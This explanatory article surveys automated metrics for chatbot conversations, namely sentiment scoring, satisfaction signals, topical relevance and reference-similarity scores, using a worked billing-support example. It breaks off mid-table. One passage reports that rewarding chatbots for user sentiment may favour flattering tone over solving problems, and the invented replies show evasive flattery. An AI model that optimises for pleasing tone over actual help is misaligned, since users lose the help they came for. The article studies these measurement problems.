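# Automated linguistic metrics for chatbot conversations: sentiment, topical coherence, response relevance and their validity

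## What is being scored: turns, conversations and chatbots

Automated linguistic metrics are programs that compute a number from the text of a conversation between a person and a chatbot. The number may represent how positive the user's wording is, how closely a reply fits the question, or how far the conversation has moved from its first subject. Developers use these scores to compare versions of a chatbot, find conversations that went wrong, and choose examples for training. The scores are inexpensive and repeatable, but it is much harder to establish whether they measure what their names suggest, partly because "quality" in a conversation covers several things that can vary independently.

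The main reason to use a program is volume. By mid-2025 people were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A year later OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A person who spent ten seconds on each message would read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading one day's messages at the 2025 rate would take about 870,000 people a full working day. Researchers use software even when they only want to know what people talk about. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), for example, sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic with an automated pipeline.

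Asking users would be simpler, but they rarely click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that most chatbots offer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of records from a coding assistant inside Google, during which 372 developers held about 6,300 conversations, sent about 36,000 messages and rated roughly 200 replies, or 0.6%. Those who do click may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws in part on ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cautions that raters select themselves and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary use. So the 75.7% of Claude ratings for October 2024 that were thumbs up can't be taken as the share of all users who were content.

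Users also rarely comment in their own words. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an earlier analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, often just the single word "wrong". Paid raters can fill the gap, but this takes time and money. Van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025), in *Measure only what is measurable*, suspect that many language-technology researchers build automatic metrics largely to avoid that expense, and that few of them ask whether the text of a chat contains the information they want.

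### An example conversation, and the terms for its parts

In this invented conversation, a customer writes to a subscription service's support chatbot. The customer's first message (U1) is "I was charged twice for my March subscription. Can you refund one?" The chatbot replies (B1), "I'm sorry to hear that! Your March subscription is active, and subscriptions renew monthly." The customer writes back (U2), "Thanks, but I asked about the double charge." The chatbot replies (B2), "Great question! A double charge can happen when a subscription renews. Anything else?" The customer then asks (U3), "OK. So will I get my money back?" The chatbot's last message (B3) is "Refunds take five to seven days. Open Billing, choose the charge, and select Request refund."

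Each of these six messages is a turn, meaning one uninterrupted message by the user or the chatbot. When a program scores one of the chatbot's turns, that turn is the response, and everything before it is the context. The context of B2 is U1, B1 and U2. The result can depend on how much of the context a metric uses. B2 looks passable when compared only with U2, since it mentions a double charge, but the full context shows that it leaves out the refund the customer asked for at the start.

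Some metrics also need a reference answer, a reply written by a person, and score the response by its similarity to that reply. For U1, a support agent might have written "Yes, I've refunded the second charge." A reference-free metric needs only the context and the response. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that the field moved towards reference-free metrics because a single context allows many valid replies. "Which card shows the two payments?" would also be a sensible response to U1, but it shares almost no words with the agent's answer. Writing several reference answers helps a little, but nobody can collect every valid reply.

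Scores also differ in how much they cover. A turn-level score applies to one response, a conversation-level score to a whole conversation, and a system-level score to a chatbot, averaged over many conversations. Some qualities can be judged only across several turns. Mehri and colleagues list error recovery among the qualities of a whole dialogue, and recognizing it in the billing conversation requires reading both B1, which misses the point, and B3, which finally addresses it.

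The simplest way to turn turn-level scores into a conversation score, or conversation scores into a system score, is to average them, but averaging loses information. A conversation that opened with the useful reply and then got worse would have the same mean turn score as the billing conversation, though the customer would have had an answer four messages sooner. The loss can be worse at the system level. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026) repeat a point the computer scientist Ehud Reiter has often made, that worst-case performance may be a better guide than the average to how users experience a chatbot, because even a rare complete breakdown can make it unusable.

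### Comparing texts, and comparing scores

Many metrics depend on detecting that "refund" and "money back" are close in meaning although they share no words. Embeddings make this possible. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, usually produced by a neural network trained on a large amount of text, so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that "Can you refund me?" gets (4, 3), "I want my money back" gets (3, 4), and "Is it raining in Leeds?" gets (−3, 4).

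Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin of a graph. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow, √(a₁² + a₂²), which is 5 for all three texts. The two requests for money give (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. The refund request and the question about rain give (4×(−3) + 3×4) / 25 = 0, so their arrows are at a right angle. A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect the value, so replacing (4, 3) with (8, 6) changes nothing. Texts can be used in similar ways without meaning the same thing. For example, "You will get a refund" and "You will not get a refund" appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings can be close together.

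The standard way to check whether a metric agrees with people, as Mehri and colleagues describe it, is to correlate its scores with human ratings, using Pearson's or Spearman's coefficient. The ratings come either from the user or from an outside rater who reads the conversation afterwards.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1, where the points lie exactly on a falling line, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where they lie exactly on a rising line. It equals the cosine similarity of the two lists after each has had its own average subtracted. Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks, so it depends only on order. If a metric gives four responses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a person gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, Spearman is 1 because the order is identical.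 Pearson is about 0.90 because the metric's jump from 0.3 to 0.9 keeps the points from lying on a straight line.

Neither coefficient is affected by a constant gap, so the scores of a rater who always gives one point less than a colleague correlate perfectly with the colleague's. The metrics that dialogue researchers first borrowed from machine translation correlated weakly with human ratings because the metrics were poor, but Mehri and colleagues point out that a correlation can also be low because the metric measures different aspects of a response from those the rater judges.

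### What "quality" mixes together

Psychologists use the word "construct" for what a test is meant to measure. Braggaar and colleagues apply the term to chatbots and distinguish a construct from a metric, which is the procedure that produces the number. Five constructs matter most here, and the evidence for each is found in a different place.

| Construct | The question | What one must know to answer it |
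|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the response address the context, whether or not it is correct? | The context and the response |
| Topical coherence | Do the turns hang together in subject matter? | The whole conversation |
| Correctness | Are the statements in the response true? | The facts, such as billing records and refund rules |
| User satisfaction | Is the user content with the conversation? | The user's own opinion |
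| Task success | Did the user get what they came for? | What happened afterwards |

In principle, only the first two can be determined from the text alone. For the other three, the text gives clues at best. Relevance and truth do not guarantee each other. Satisfaction can also differ from correctness. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be annoyed by a right answer they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. Task success is also easy to misjudge. Companies often treat a low number of handovers to human employees as a sign that a chatbot is effective, but Braggaar and colleagues observe that this number leaves out customers who simply give up.

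Researchers have not kept these constructs separate, and often have not agreed on what to call them. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, surveyed 20 papers on chatbots built for open-ended conversation. Human raters in these papers scored qualities under 21 different names, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. After comparing the definitions, Finch and Choi concluded that the papers used six names for relevance: relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic and sensibleness.

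Papers also use the same name for different qualities. One of the surveyed papers defined "coherence" as the relevance of a response to the input, and another as the smoothness of the whole dialogue. "Consistency" meant good grammar in one paper, while Finch and Choi use it only to mean that a chatbot does not contradict what is already known about it. Papers that used the same name often used different scales. Nine papers had people rate fluency, on scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Readers have to check the rating instructions before comparing the results of two such papers.

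Studies of task-oriented chatbots, the kind that book tables and handle refunds, are no more consistent in what they measure. Braggaar and colleagues reviewed 122 studies published up to 2021 and counted 109 constructs. Satisfaction was the most common, followed by correctness, then quality and efficiency, which tied. Few of the studies defined what they were measuring. Raters in one study had to answer "How relevant/correct is the answer retrieved", which gave them no good way to rate an answer that was relevant but wrong. "Quality" was the vaguest of the four terms. In one study it combined non-repetition, consistency and fluency, while in another "quality of information" meant something close to correctness. Researchers also used metrics inconsistently. They used BLEU, a score for the overlap in wording between a response and a reference answer, to measure more than five constructs.

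In the same review, satisfaction was measured only by asking people, almost always with a survey. That seems right for something that is a person's opinion, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to infer satisfaction from a transcript. According to Van Miltenburg and colleagues, language-technology researchers mostly study intrinsic properties of the conversation, such as relevance and coherence, while communication scientists mostly study extrinsic properties, which belong to the person, such as satisfaction or a customer's attitude to the brand. Inferring extrinsic properties from intrinsic ones requires a conversation with enough content, and a chat made up of button presses and yes-or-no answers may reveal almost nothing about what the user thought.

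Outside readers also have trouble with this. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a university competition in building chatbots, with 20 at each point of the users' five-point ratings. One of them then rated the same conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.13. Collapsing the scale to "low" and "high" raised it only to 0.22. Users had given full marks to 20 conversations, while the researcher gave full marks to three.

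The expert's relevance scores matched the expert's own overall ratings much more closely than they matched the users'. The average relevance score rose from 1.94 in the conversations the expert rated worst overall to 4.33 in those the expert rated best, but only from 2.20 to 3.30 when the conversations were grouped by the users' ratings. These results come from one expert and one chatbot, and the match is probably closer partly because the same person gave both scores. Still, they are a reason to check whether a "human rating" came from the person in the conversation or from an outside reader.

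Mehri and colleagues doubt that a general definition of good dialogue exists. When someone is reserving a table, replies must be relevant and factual but need not be engaging, whereas in casual chat, being engaging matters more. They recommend scoring narrower qualities separately and weighting them to suit each application.

### How a careful reader would judge the replies

Each reply in the billing conversation scores differently on different qualities. B1 is on the right subject and sounds sympathetic. Both of its statements, that the subscription is active and that subscriptions renew monthly, may well be true. But the customer reported two charges for one month and asked for a refund of one of them. B1 deals with neither the report nor the request, so a careful reader would call it largely irrelevant.

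B2 is closer because it addresses the double charge. Its explanation is doubtful, because a monthly renewal accounts for only one payment in March and the complaint is about two, but a reader cannot rule it out without the billing record. "Great question!" is warm but adds no information. The refund request goes unanswered a second time, and B2 asks "Anything else?" as if the matter were closed.

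B3 is the first useful reply. It gives a waiting time and three steps but no apology or compliment, so the most helpful of the three replies is also the least friendly. The customer asked whether the money would come back, and B3 explains how to request it but doesn't confirm that the request will succeed. The reply is correct only if the Billing page has that option and the company's refunds really take five to seven days.

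The conversation as a whole stays on billing, so its topical coherence is high, but the customer had to ask three times. Satisfaction is harder to judge. "Thanks" in U2 comes just before a complaint, and "OK" in U3 comes just before a repeated request, so neither is good evidence that the customer was satisfied. Braggaar and colleagues reach a similar view using a chat they invented about returning a pair of shoes. That customer stays polite throughout but may still be unhappy with the chatbot, so someone has to ask. Nobody asks in the billing conversation, and the customer writes nothing after B3. The transcript also doesn't show whether the refund arrived, which would have to be checked against the bank statement.

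## Sentiment: the emotional tone of what users and chatbots say

A sentiment score measures how positive or negative a text's wording is, usually on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for neutral. Companies compute it for chatbot conversations, hoping to learn from users' tone what they think of the replies without asking them. The programs that produce the score, called sentiment analysers, either look words up in a list, apply a classifier trained on labelled examples, or ask a large language model how positive or negative the text is.

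### Word lists with rules

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) introduced *VADER*, a word-list analyser for social media posts that is simple enough to work through by hand. They gathered more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They then dropped terms whose ratings averaged zero or varied widely, which left about 7,500. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5, and any word missing from the list counts as 0.

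To score a message, VADER looks up each word, adjusts the values by a few rules and adds them up. It then converts the sum, s, to a number between −1 and 1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

A sum of 1 gives 1/√16, or 0.25, and a sum of 7 gives 7/√64, or 0.875, so the score levels off as emotional words accumulate. VADER adds the values instead of averaging them, so a long message with many mildly positive words can score as high as a short, very enthusiastic one. VADER's *Python Code Example* scores longer texts sentence by sentence.

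Hutto, Klein and colleagues give the rules as a short program in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*. A negating word such as "not" within the three words before an emotional word multiplies that word's value by −0.74, so "good", at 1.9, becomes about −1.41 in "not good". An intensifier such as "very" moves the value up to 0.293 further from zero. Writing the emotional word in capitals moves it another 0.733, unless the rest of the message is in capitals too. Each exclamation mark, up to the fourth, strengthens the total by 0.292. If the message contains "but", the program halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.

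The "but" rule suits reviews. In Hutto and Gilbert's example, "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", the rule lowers "great" to 1.55 and strengthens "horrible" to −3.75. The sum is −2.2, which gives a score of −0.49. Without the rule, the sum would be 0.6 and the score would be 0.15, which is wrongly positive.

The "but" rule works less well on U2 of the billing conversation, "Thanks, but I asked about the double charge." Suppose that "thanks" is worth 1.9, the same as "good", and that the other words are neutral. On its own, "Thanks" would score 1.9/√(1.9² + 15), or 0.44. The "but" halves its value to 0.95, which lowers the score to 0.95/√(0.95² + 15), or 0.24. VADER also multiplies the values of words after "but" by 1.5, but the complaint contains no emotional words, so its value stays at zero. The rule therefore weakens the thanks while the objection has no effect on the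 score, and the message would score above zero whatever positive value "thanks" had.

The customer's third request for help, U3 ("OK. So will I get my money back?"), scores even higher than the second. If "OK" has the same value as "okay", the rule for capitals treats it as shouted and raises it from 0.9 to 1.633, which gives a score of 0.39.

Turning the score into a label requires a cut-off, and VADER users choose different ones. Hutto and Gilbert call a text positive if it scores 0.05 or higher. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 in a customer-service experiment, and VADER's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 as typical. U2, which scores 0.24, is positive under the two lower cut-offs and neutral under the highest. A published share of "positive messages" therefore means little unless the study also reports its cut-off.

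On about 4,200 tweets, Hutto and Gilbert found a correlation of 0.881 between VADER's scores and the average rating of 20 people, nearly the same as the 0.888 that individual raters reached. This is strong evidence that VADER captures how a tweet sounds to strangers, but weaker evidence that it captures what the writer felt, which the raters had no way of knowing. Tweets are also an easy case, because people often post them to say what they think, whereas a support customer writes to get something done.

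### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

A trained classifier learns its word values from examples that people have labelled positive or negative. Naive Bayes, one of the methods Hutto and Gilbert compared with VADER, counts how often each word occurs in each group and multiplies the resulting ratios, assuming that words occur independently.

Suppose that in a set of labelled support chats "thanks" is six times as common in positive messages as in negative ones, while "but" is half as common and "asked" a quarter as common. If the two groups are the same size and the remaining words are equally common in both, the odds that U2 is positive are 6 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 0.75 to 1, which is a probability of 0.43. The classifier therefore rates U2 as slightly more likely to be negative. The word "asked" makes the difference because customers in these imagined chats tend to write "I asked"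 when they are repeating themselves, a pattern that a classifier could not learn from film reviews.

Training doesn't guarantee an advantage, though. Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on tweets, film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces. On three of the four, it did at least as well as 2014 classifiers trained on the same kind of text. Newer classifiers often start from a neural network such as BERT, a language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text and represents each word in light of the words around it. Such a classifier can learn that "thanks" is weaker before "but", which Naive Bayes can't do because it ignores word order.

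A prompted language model needs no labelled examples. The developer instructs it, for example, to rate a message from extremely negative to extremely positive, and it returns a label or a number. It can also take the whole context into account or detect something narrower, such as whether the user is objecting to the last reply. But its scores can't be calculated by hand, as VADER's can, and they may change with a new model or a reworded prompt.

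### Whose turns to score, and how to combine them

An analyser can score any text, so the developer has to decide whose turns to score. A user's tone may reveal a reaction to the chatbot, whereas the chatbot's tone is a matter of style, which its maker largely controls. In the billing conversation, B2 opens with "Great question!", and the 3.1 for "great" plus 0.292 for the exclamation mark give a VADER score of 0.66 if the remaining words are neutral. B3, the only useful reply, has no emotional words and scores about 0, so ranking by sentiment would put it below the evasive B2.

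A developer who judges replies by users' reactions must also decide which reply each reaction belongs to. Nam and colleagues credited each user turn to the reply just before it. This makes sense for U2, which objects to B1, and for U3, which repeats the request that B2 ignored. But B3 gets no score because the customer writes nothing after it, and neither does the last reply of any other conversation, whether it solved the problem or made the user give up. Opening messages don't count either, since they follow no reply, so a customer who arrives furious can't lower the chatbot's score before their second message.

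There are several ways to turn these scores into one for the conversation. The mean describes the overall tone, but a single turn at −1 among nine neutral ones lowers it only to −0.1. The slope of a line fitted through the scores shows whether the user's tone is improving, but with only two or three turns, a single word can determine the result. The lowest score identifies the worst moment, but it tends to be lower in long conversations simply because they contain more turns. For U2 and U3, at 0.24 and 0.39, the mean is 0.31, the slope is +0.15 per turn and the lowest score is 0.24. By these measures, the customer is contented and their mood is improving.

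Guo, Burke and Griggs (2025), in *Sentiment Matters*, compared several such summaries with what users reported. Fifty people each had a typed conversation with each of four simulated driverless shared vehicles, for a total of 200 conversations and 2,136 exchanges. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo played the vehicles, with different instructions for each. After each conversation, participants rated how positive the vehicle's replies had been, among other things.

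Guo and colleagues then scored every reply by the vehicle, but not the users' turns, using both TextBlob (a word-list program) and GPT-4o mini (a small OpenAI model), which they prompted for a number from −1 to 1. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each summary and the participants' ratings.

| Summary of a conversation's scores | GPT-4o mini | TextBlob |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.199 | 0.089 |
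| Mean | 0.182 | 0.089 |
| Median | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| Highest | −0.089 | 0.021 |

Only the language model's lowest and mean scores had correlations that chance would not easily explain. The correlation was slightly stronger for the lowest score (0.199) than for the mean (0.182), which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that a vehicle's worst reply, such as a refusal, affects the whole experience. That is plausible, but the difference is far too small to establish it in 200 conversations, particularly as each participant supplied four of them.

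Even the best figure is low for what should have been an easy test, since the participants and the programs were both rating the tone of the vehicle's replies. In each of the four versions of the vehicle, the participants' rating of tone was the best single predictor of how good they thought the service was. Some of that link may come from people in a good mood giving high ratings throughout the survey. A developer can't assume that a computed tone score will also predict how good people think the service is, because the computed score barely agreed with perceived tone. Guo and colleagues suspect that participants were rating the conversation as a whole, not the wording of individual replies.

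### How well a user's tone tracks satisfaction

Nam and colleagues studied the messages that developers sent to Google's internal coding assistant. From over 10,000 users, they randomly selected 372 who had made more than ten requests in the nine weeks. This threshold, which they based on the median, excluded people who were only trying the tool, but also anyone who disliked it and stopped using it early.

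Nam and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, sort each message after the first into one of five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive, which they scored as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model often labelled pasted error messages as negative because they are full of words such as "failed". When a message was labelled negative, the researchers therefore used a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the pasted text, and the model scored only the developer's words.

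About 7% of all user messages scored negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral, and the rest were opening messages without a score. Only 0.2% were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive. About 8% of messages expressed some positive or negative sentiment, around 13 times the 0.6% that came with a thumbs rating. Nam and colleagues suggest that complaints outnumber praise because a complaint can get the developer a better answer, while praise usually gets nothing.

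The researchers checked the program's sentiment labels against thumbs ratings and against their own labels. Only 32 messages had both a thumbs rating and a positive or negative label, and in these the two were associated more strongly than chance would explain. For the larger check, two of the researchers labelled 50 messages from each category, reading each one with the turns around it. The program's label matched theirs for 75% of messages overall, with 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones.

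The 75% for neutral messages matters more than the total. The sampling by category suggests it means that a quarter of the messages the program called neutral did carry some feeling. If so, the program missed feeling in about 19% of all messages, more than twice the 8% in which it found any. The method would still be useful for its stated purpose of finding examples for people to read, but a low count of negative messages would not show that users were content.

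Nam and colleagues also tested whether sentiment predicted continued use. They averaged each developer's sentiment over four weeks and checked whether the developer used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in who came back. Developers who didn't return tended to have more negative scores, but people also stop using a tool because a project ends or a colleague recommends another one. Nam and colleagues describe the link as modest and don't claim that frustration caused developers to leave.

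None of these checks used users' own reports of how they felt about each reply, but *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used data from people who had marked which of ChatGPT's replies dissatisfied them. The researchers, most of them at Tohoku University in Japan, counted a user's message as dissatisfied if it directly followed a marked reply. By this definition, 17.8% of the 824 English messages, drawn from 107 conversations, were dissatisfied. The researchers then tested how well various programs could identify those messages.

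They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which average precision estimates. The program ranks all the messages from most to least likely to be dissatisfied. For each message that really is dissatisfied, precision is the share of dissatisfied messages in the ranking up to and including it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the dissatisfied messages among five rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and average precision is 75%. A perfect ranking gets 100%, while a random one gets roughly the share of dissatisfied messages in the data, here 17.8%.

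The best program that read only the user's message, a small version of BERT trained on part of the data, reached 33.1%. Roughly one in three of the messages it ranked near the top expressed dissatisfaction, compared with fewer than one in five in a random order. Adding the user's previous message raised the score to 33.2%. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that Saito and colleagues prompted without training it on the task, got about 26%. When the small BERT model read only ChatGPT's reply, it reached 32.0%, a difference from 33.1% that is within the variation between random splits of the data. GPT-5.1 did score higher when it read the user's message instead of the reply, but its scores were lower than BERT's throughout.

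Much of the gap between this 33% and the 75% agreement at Google arises because dissatisfied messages are a minority. Among 1,000 messages, 178 of them dissatisfied, a program that caught 75% of the dissatisfied messages and wrongly flagged 25% of the others would flag about 134 correctly and 206 wrongly, so only 39% of its flags would be right. The two studies also defined the right answer differently. At Google, outside readers judged the tone of a message, whereas Saito and colleagues used what the users themselves reported, including any dissatisfaction that didn't show in the wording.

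A better program might exceed 33%, since the BERT model was trained on only about 500 messages and GPT-5.1 is not OpenAI's newest model. However, messages from one conversation could end up in both the training and the test data, which may have inflated the trained programs' results. The data would also limit a better program. Saito and colleagues note that users marked very similar messages as dissatisfied in some cases and not in others, and no analyser can separate those by reading the messages alone.

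### Why tone and satisfaction differ

Politeness is the simplest reason. An analyser that counts the "Thanks" in U2 as approval mistakes manners for an opinion.

Many corrections have no emotional wording. In one conversation from the data that Saito and colleagues used, ChatGPT wrote an Instagram profile for a watch shop, and the dissatisfied user answered "SHORTER". In another, a user asked for "10 more" ideas, got a reply they marked as dissatisfying, and wrote "5 more". A list of emotional words would not detect either correction. Counting correcting phrases, such as "I asked about" in U2, can catch some of what sentiment misses, but it would not catch "5 more".

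A change in how a user writes can be a better sign of dissatisfaction than the wording itself. Saito and colleagues tried anomaly detection, which turns messages into embeddings and flags those that lie unusually far from their neighbours. With the best combination of methods, average precision was 20.0% using the current message alone and 32.8% when the user's previous message was added. The dissatisfied messages that this helped detect were short, about 10 words on average, and differed in style from the user's previous message. The method had trouble with "5 more" because it was so similar to "10 more". Context can also cause errors, as when GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged a user who had only pasted a line of code, apparently because it didn't follow on from the chatbot's reply.

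Users may also be angry about something other than the chatbot. The billing customer had lost money before the conversation began. Brun and colleagues gave 30 volunteers an imaginary computer problem and a mood, such as that of someone who has had a rough day at work, before they used a support chatbot. The volunteers' negative feelings averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale before the conversation and 1.90 afterwards, whichever of two chatbots they used. A negative message early in such a conversation reflects the day at work as much as the chatbot's reply. A user can also be having a good conversation while still cursing the software that prompted it.

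Finally, people can be pleased with an answer that didn't help them. One of the two chatbots in the same experiment adapted its tone to the user's mood, which it estimated with VADER, while the other stayed matter-of-fact. Participants rated the adaptive chatbot higher for having the necessary knowledge (4.36 versus 3.44 out of 5) and for trust (4.14 versus 3.13). Yet the share who said their problem was solved did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment had only 30 participants, who were friends and relatives of the researchers, so the sizes of these gaps are very uncertain. But if the pattern holds, including sentiment in a combined score or training a chatbot on users' approval may reward a chatbot for its tone rather than for solving users' problems.

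Measured satisfaction depends on how people are asked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, collected 1,206 sessions in which paid participants chatted with one of six language models and then answered questions from an automated interviewer. When asked for a rating, participants gave an average of 4.58 out of 5. A language model also scored their written general impressions from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), and these averaged only 1.97.

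The two measures ranked the chatbots differently. Meta's Llama had the highest explicit rating, at 4.71, but the second-lowest score for general impressions. DeepSeek's R1 had the lowest explicit rating but the second-highest score for impressions. The sentiment in this study comes from interview answers in which people were asked for their opinions, and a program's mistakes may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, checking a sentiment score against star ratings could lead a developer to a different verdict than checking it against what users say in an interview.

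### Sarcasm, dialect and other languages

VADER's only means of handling sarcasm is a list of seven fixed phrases with their own values, including "yeah right" at −2. It matches these phrases only in lower case, so it misses "Yeah right" at the start of a message, where a sarcastic user might well put it. It can't detect sarcasm in any other wording. If the billing customer had checked the account again and written "Great, now there are three of them", VADER would have returned 0.62. A language model that reads the earlier turns has the information it needs to recognise the sarcasm, but Guo and colleagues list missed nuance as one possible reason for the low correlations they found with GPT-4o mini.

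The same list of phrases gives high positive values to "the bomb" and "bad ass", because scoring the words separately would be misleading. Dialects contain many more such reversals than the list's seven entries. Hutto and Gilbert's method of choosing word values also favours majority usage. Raters had to pass an English comprehension test and match known average ratings before they could start, and they were told to give the value that most other people would choose. This made the ratings consistent, but it also means that a word used in a minority sense gets the majority's value. A high correlation over thousands of tweets is therefore compatible with frequent errors for one group of writers.

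Cues can also fail to carry over from one language to another. Saito and colleagues repeated their anomaly detection on smaller sets of Polish, Spanish and Japanese conversations. The user's previous message, which had helped a lot in English, made little difference in Polish and Japanese. One dissatisfied Polish user repeated almost all of an earlier request, but the program did not detect the dissatisfaction. The user had left out the accents that Polish spelling requires, as people often do when typing quickly, and Saito and colleagues think this may have made the message harder to process. A Japanese user repeated much of an earlier message to correct the chatbot about which broadcasts they meant, but had not marked the chatbot's reply as dissatisfying.

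Saito and colleagues suggest that Japanese speakers may express dissatisfaction less openly, citing earlier research on how much people disclose about themselves. Their own data included only 50 dissatisfied messages in Japanese, 20 in Polish and six in Spanish, too few to distinguish a difference between languages from the habits of a handful of users.

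## Similarity: comparing a response with a reference answer or with the question

A similarity score measures how much two texts have in common, in wording or meaning. Developers compare a chatbot's response with a reference answer to estimate its quality, or with something the user wrote to estimate its relevance. Similarity differs from both quality and relevance, and the way programs compute it shows where the differences arise.

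### Counting shared words

The oldest similarity scores, such as BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from automatic summarisation, count the words a response shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference answer to U1 is again "Yes, I've refunded the second charge." One chatbot replies, "Yes, I've noted the second charge", which doesn't give the customer a refund. Another replies, "We've sent back the extra payment", which is what the customer wanted.

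BLEU finds the share of the response's single words that also occur in the reference answer, then does the same for runs of two words, three words and so on, and combines the shares:

BLEU-N = b × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

P₁ is the share of single words that match, P₂ is the share of two-word runs that match, and N is the length of the longest run counted. The factor b lowers the score of a response that is shorter than the reference answer, and equals 1 here because all three texts have six words. Five of the useless reply's six words match, as do three of its five two-word runs, so its BLEU-2 score is √(5/6 × 3/5), or 0.71. The useful reply shares only the word "the" with the reference answer, so it has no matching two-word run and scores 0. BLEU-4, the most common version, gives both replies 0 because neither shares a four-word run with the reference answer. Many programs add a small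 constant to avoid such zeros.

ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The useless reply shares five words out of six ("Yes, I've … the second charge") and scores 0.83, while the useful one scores 0.17. A third metric, METEOR, also counts synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of the same word as matches.

### Comparing meanings with embeddings

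Embeddings can give credit for paraphrases such as "sent back". The early embedding metrics give each word its own embedding and differ in how they get from words to a score for the whole text. To see how, take the reference answer "Refund sent" and the response "Money returned today", with these invented embeddings:

| Text | Word | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | refund | (1, 0) |
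| Reference answer | sent | (0, 1) |
| Response | money | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Response | returned | (0, 1) |
| Response | today | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The *embedding average* is the mean of a text's k word embeddings, e = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k) / k. It is (0.5, 0.5) for the reference answer and (0.07, 0.8) for the response, and their cosine similarity is 0.76. The word "today", which has no counterpart in the reference answer, lowers the score.

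For each position in the list, *vector extrema* takes the value furthest from zero among all the words. Common words tend to have values near zero because they occur in many contexts, so the extreme values should come from the informative words. In this example, the reference answer becomes (1, 1) and the response (0.8, 1), with a cosine of 0.99, and "today" has no effect.

*Greedy matching* skips the text embedding and pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text:

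score = ½ × (mean best cosine of the reference answer's words + mean best cosine of the response's words)

"Refund" matches "money" at 0.8 and "sent" matches "returned" at 1, for a mean of 0.9. In the other direction, the best matches are 0.8, 1 and 0.8, for a mean of 0.87. The score is 0.88.

So the same two texts score 0.76, 0.99 or 0.88, depending on the method. All three ignore word order, so they treat "the bank charged the customer" and "the customer charged the bank" as identical. Whole-sentence embeddings avoid this. A neural network processes the entire sentence and produces a single embedding for it, so comparing two sentences takes only one cosine.

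Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept the word-by-word matching but took the embeddings from BERT, which gives "charge" different numbers in "double charge" and "charge your phone". Recall, R, is the mean best cosine of the reference answer's words, and precision, P, is that of the response's words. The final score combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

With the values above, R is 0.9, P is 0.87 and F is 0.88. Users can give more weight to rare words. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them with (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 would become 0.4. This makes scores easier to read but doesn't change their order.

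In tests on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human ratings better than earlier metrics did. But a reply in a conversation can vary much more than a translation, which has to convey what the original says, or a caption, which has to describe the picture.

### One context, many good replies

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) did more than any other study to discredit these metrics for dialogue. It used casual conversations from Twitter and technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers took 20 contexts from each collection and gathered five responses to each context. One was a random message from elsewhere in the collection, three came from different dialogue programs, and a person wrote the fifth. Twenty-five computer science volunteers rated how appropriate each response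 was, from 1 to 5. The researchers also scored the responses with each metric, using the reply from the original conversation as the reference answer. They then compared these scores with the volunteers' ratings, leaving out two volunteers who agreed too little with the others.

| Metric | Spearman correlation, Twitter | Spearman correlation, Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
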